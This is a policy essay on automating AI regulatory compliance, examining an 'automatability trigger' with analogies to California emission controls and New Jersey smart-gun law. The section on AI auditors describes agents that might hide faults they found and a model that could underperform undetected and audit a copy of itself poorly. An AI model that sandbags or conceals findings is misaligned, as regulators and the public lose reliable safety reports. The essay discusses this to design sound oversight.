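In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to take over much of the work that AI regulation creates. Agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run evaluations, help interpret its internal workings, write transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. As agents improved, companies could reach a given level of safety at lower cost. Some duties would stay expensive, because software cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a six-month waiting period before a developer may release a model's weights.

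Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, goes further and predicts that compliance will soon cost so little that legislators should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm counts only paperwork, analysis and similar office work as part of that burden, not changes a law requires to the product itself, so a developer that has to withdraw a dangerous model would bear no compliance burden for doing so. Ohm also accepts that software cannot fully replace a board's review or a public consultation. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, agree that only algorithms will be able to keep AI systems compliant at the necessary speed and scale, but say that researchers have yet to specify how those algorithms would work.

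Falling costs help only if the tools arrive before the duty does. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a bill restricting the export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to meet these conditions:

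- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- Every regulated company can use it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily check.

The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. A shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), presents the trigger as a political bargain in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit now to a rule that will start later. A fixed starting date could turn out to be too early or too late, but the trigger depends on how the technology develops. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect models to be less dangerous before AI can automate compliance than afterwards, at least for risks that grow with general ability.

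They concede that some dangers may arrive before the tools do. For example, when the attack on Hugging Face happened, METR's investigators still could not fully trust an AI model to interpret what the agents had done.

The sample trigger would also be hard to satisfy. An examiner would have to try a tool on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Nobody has 300 such models, and confirming that each one was dangerous would take the expensive human trials that the tool is supposed to replace. If the law allowed a 10% miss rate, 29 models would be enough. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that their text does not force the secretary to decide, so an administration that disliked the rule could delay it indefinitely.

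### Who would build the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the trigger would itself encourage companies to build tools, because they could expect a market for them. That market could be small. If the rule covered three models a year from each of eight developers, a supplier charging $10,000 per model would earn at most $240,000 a year. The supplier would also have to pay to develop the tool before knowing whether it would pass. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidised computing, shared data sets, early access to restricted models and advance purchase commitments. A trigger for a small market would probably need some of these to work.

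Two American states have tried similar triggers for other products. In 1960, California passed a law that would require exhaust controls on new cars only after a state board had certified at least two devices. The requirement would take effect within a year of that certification, according to the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961). The attorney general's office thought legislators had asked for two devices to encourage research, according to Kennedy and Weekes's *Control of Automobile Emissions*.

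Suppliers responded quickly. The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index* shows that four teams from outside the car industry applied for certification between February and September 1961. They spent about $20 million on their devices, according to TIME's *Autos*. The carmakers had agreed among themselves to aim for the 1967 model year, but the board approved all four outside devices in June 1964, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Carmakers never used any of the four on new cars, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions law. They preferred their own systems, including a set of engine changes that Chrysler's engineers had judged sufficient in 1962.

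California therefore got controls a year earlier than the industry had planned, but the outside companies that made this possible lost the market they had expected. Their devices had made it harder for carmakers to argue that the standards were out of reach. TIME reported that in a later antitrust suit, the Justice Department alleged that carmakers had acted only because outsiders had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing.

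The sponsor of a 2002 New Jersey law wanted to encourage research on "smart" guns, which fire only for their owner. Once smart guns were available anywhere in the country, all handguns sold in New Jersey would have to be smart within 30 months. The law instead discouraged shops from selling them, because doing so would have brought on a rule that many gun owners hated. MPR News reported in *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) that two shops in other states announced they would stock a smart gun, then backed down after angry calls and, in one case, death threats. The sponsor conceded that the mandate had become an obstacle to the technology.

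According to Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, the state never applied the rule because officials found no qualifying gun on sale. In 2019 the state replaced it with a requirement that gun shops offer a smart gun (FOX 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available*). People still disagree about why no qualifying gun was on sale. In WHYY's *A Jersey mystery*, a former campaigner for the law says gun companies knew how to make smart guns but refused to, while a gun-club leader says the technology did not exist.

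The two products differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a trigger works better when the people who can set it off gain from doing so. In AI, independent toolmakers would gain, while developers that wanted to avoid the rule would not. Toolmakers need developers' models and transcripts to build anything useful, so developers could block the trigger by refusing access. A law with a trigger should therefore require developers to give toolmakers access from the start. A promise to buy the first qualifying tools would also protect toolmakers from what happened to California's suppliers.

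### What a mandate adds to falling prices

Waiting has an obvious attraction when the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At a learning rate of 12%, the number of doublings n that would match a fivefold fall is given by

0.88^n = 1/5

which makes n about 13. A tenfold fall takes 18 doublings. To match general progress through experience alone, evaluators would have to multiply their cumulative output by at least 6,000 every year.

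A government should not mandate tests in the hope of making the computing they use cheaper, because general progress lowers that price much faster than any plausible mandate would. On the earlier assumptions, five years of yearly audits of eight developers would cut the cost of an audit by about 10%. At current rates, the price of computing for a fixed level of performance falls that much in about three weeks. Even 25,000 mass-market assessments, which would cut the cost by 68%, would match only six to nine months of general progress.

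But computing is only part of an audit's cost. Suppose an audit costs $400,000, of which $360,000 is labour and $40,000 is computing. If computing becomes five times cheaper each year, waiting two years saves $38,400. If five years of practice made the labour 10% cheaper, that would save almost as much, $36,000. The buyer would save far more, $180,000, if AI agents took over half the labour.

A mandate can also provide things that cheaper computing does not, most importantly access. A tool that reads transcripts for a cent each is useless to an auditor if the developer will not share the transcripts. A law can require developers to share them from the day it takes effect, without waiting for a learning curve.

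Test tasks also need buyers. AI models can draft tasks, but experts still have to check them, and a mandate spreads the cost of checking over more evaluations.

Auditors develop expert judgement by working on cases. They decide whether an odd event in a transcript is a harmless mistake or a sign of something worse, and learn from what happens later. Public trust also requires a record of past audits, so that people can compare auditors' conclusions with later incidents. A government that waits five years for cheap tools will have no such record when it gets them.

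### When the auditor is also an AI model

How much labour agents can take over depends partly on whether people can easily check their results. If an agent reports a jailbreak, a person can rerun it in minutes. But an agent that reports no weaknesses may have searched well, searched badly or hidden what it found, and its report would look the same in all three cases. Agents can therefore take over much of the search for faults before anyone can rely on them to declare a model safe.

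This matters most when the auditor resembles the model under test. A model that can underperform undetected, as GPT-6 Astra could, might also audit a copy of itself poorly. Using a second model helps only if the two make different mistakes. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of faults. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, for example because their developers used similar training data, both will miss about 5%.

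Evaluators can estimate the overlap by planting faults and counting how many escape both reviewers. They would have to repeat this for each new pair of models, and people would have to design at least some of the faults. A mandate could fund this work, which developers have little reason to do thoroughly for their own models.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance tools with fewer inspections, or by presuming they obeyed the law unless shown otherwise. This would create demand for the tools, but it would also make a tool's blind spots more valuable to a developer that wanted to hide something. Regulators should therefore keep some unannounced human checks even at these companies.

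### The costs of moving early and of waiting

An early mandate can lock in a weak method. Suppliers build software around the required test and developers train staff to pass it, so both have a reason to oppose a better test. Ojanen's *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* examines one protection, the European Union's principle that a law should address what technologies do without favouring any of them. The principle is harder to apply to AI testing, because regulators cannot measure a model's safety directly and often have to require a specific test.

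California's delay helped it correct its exhaust test. In 1961, the state adopted a procedure based on a driving pattern from the carmakers' trade association. It simplified the procedure in January 1964 and later that year developed another, modelled on morning rush-hour traffic in Los Angeles. Carmakers did not yet have to pass an exhaust test, so the changes did not disrupt existing designs.

Fixed costs also favour large firms. A $360,000 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.07% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $10 million 3.6%. The American state laws apply their heaviest duties only above $500 million, so this objection is stronger against a rule that also covers smaller firms. Compliance costs may also rise over time. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41%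 of the cost of steel.

The drawbacks of waiting are harder to see. Without buyers, few people train as auditors, and the best testers may go to work for developers. Nobody records which tests missed which failures, so regulators imposing a later mandate would have little idea what to require. The first auditors would still make beginners' mistakes, but they would be testing more capable models.

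The speed of AI development makes both mandating now and waiting worse. The two systems whose safeguards the UK AI Security Institute compared came out six months apart. If a new generation arrives every six months, the five and a half years between California's law and its first controlled cars would span 11 generations. The two decades of cost studies on scrubbers would span 40, and the year and a half between the passage of Illinois's audit law and its first audits would span three.

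If safety techniques improved only as fast as pollution control did, the improvements would come too late for any particular model. But general auditing skills, software, access rules and institutions carry over from one model to the next, and a government can start building them before it knows which test to require. Starting early also does more good when models change quickly, because each year of delay means two more generations get less scrutiny.

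### Pilots, stages and expiry dates

A government can phase in a mandate's requirements. Access and record-keeping requirements can begin immediately because they need no new tools, while requirements that depend on immature methods can start later. The table gives one possible schedule.

| When | What happens | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Developers keep transcripts in a common format and give auditors access | Toolmakers and later auditors need the records |
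| After six months | Developers run a standard set of automated attacks | Such tests already exist and cost little |
| During the first two years | The government pays for six pilot audits | Auditors practise, and mistakes in the method have no legal effect |
| When two independent tools qualify, or after two years at the latest | Developers use automated review on their agents' transcripts | Toolmakers can bring the date forward, but nobody can block it |
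| After two years | Yearly expert audits begin | The pilots have trained the first auditors |

At $400,000 each, the six pilot audits would cost $2.4 million. They would show how many hours the work takes, a figure evaluators rarely publish, and whether two teams that audit the same developer reach similar conclusions. The results may be too encouraging if developers volunteer for the pilot, since those with something to hide are less likely to take part.

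The main weakness of the automatability trigger is that a developer could delay the duty by withholding data from toolmakers, or an official could delay it by refusing to certify anything. The final date in the fourth row limits that delay to two years at most. If no good tool existed by then, developers would have to pay people to do the review, perhaps on a sample of transcripts, so they would have a strong reason to help toolmakers succeed.

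California also shows how to relax a trigger that is too strict. Critics compared its two-device rule to waiting for a second polio vaccine before using the first, which would have left many more children disabled. The legislature eventually let the duty begin with one device if it cost no more than $65, needed no more than $15 of maintenance a year and lasted 50,000 miles. The patent holder also had to license other manufacturers. An AI law could similarly accept a single tool if its owner agreed to a price limit and let competitors sell it.

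Public purchasing can start before any of these duties take effect. In January 1964, Los Angeles County officials said that any Chrysler cars they bought for the county's fleet of 4,000 vehicles must have the company's new emission controls. Ford then began fitting controls to some of the cars it sold to the county. The county's announcement came five months before the state triggered its mandate by approving control devices, and it gave carmakers a reason to use equipment they already had. A health service or defence ministry could likewise prefer AI developers that accept a pilot audit.

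Expiry dates make it less risky to start with an imperfect test. A law could make the duty to undergo testing permanent but let each required method lapse after two years, or about four generations of models, unless the regulator renewed it. The regulator would need to publish the replacement at least six months ahead, so that auditors could prepare and developers could not escape testing in a gap between methods. Without expiry dates, old requirements can outlive their purpose. When California rewrote its pollution law in 1967, it kept what Kennedy and Weekes called "a vestigial appendage", a clause about certifying two devices even though two were no longer necessary.
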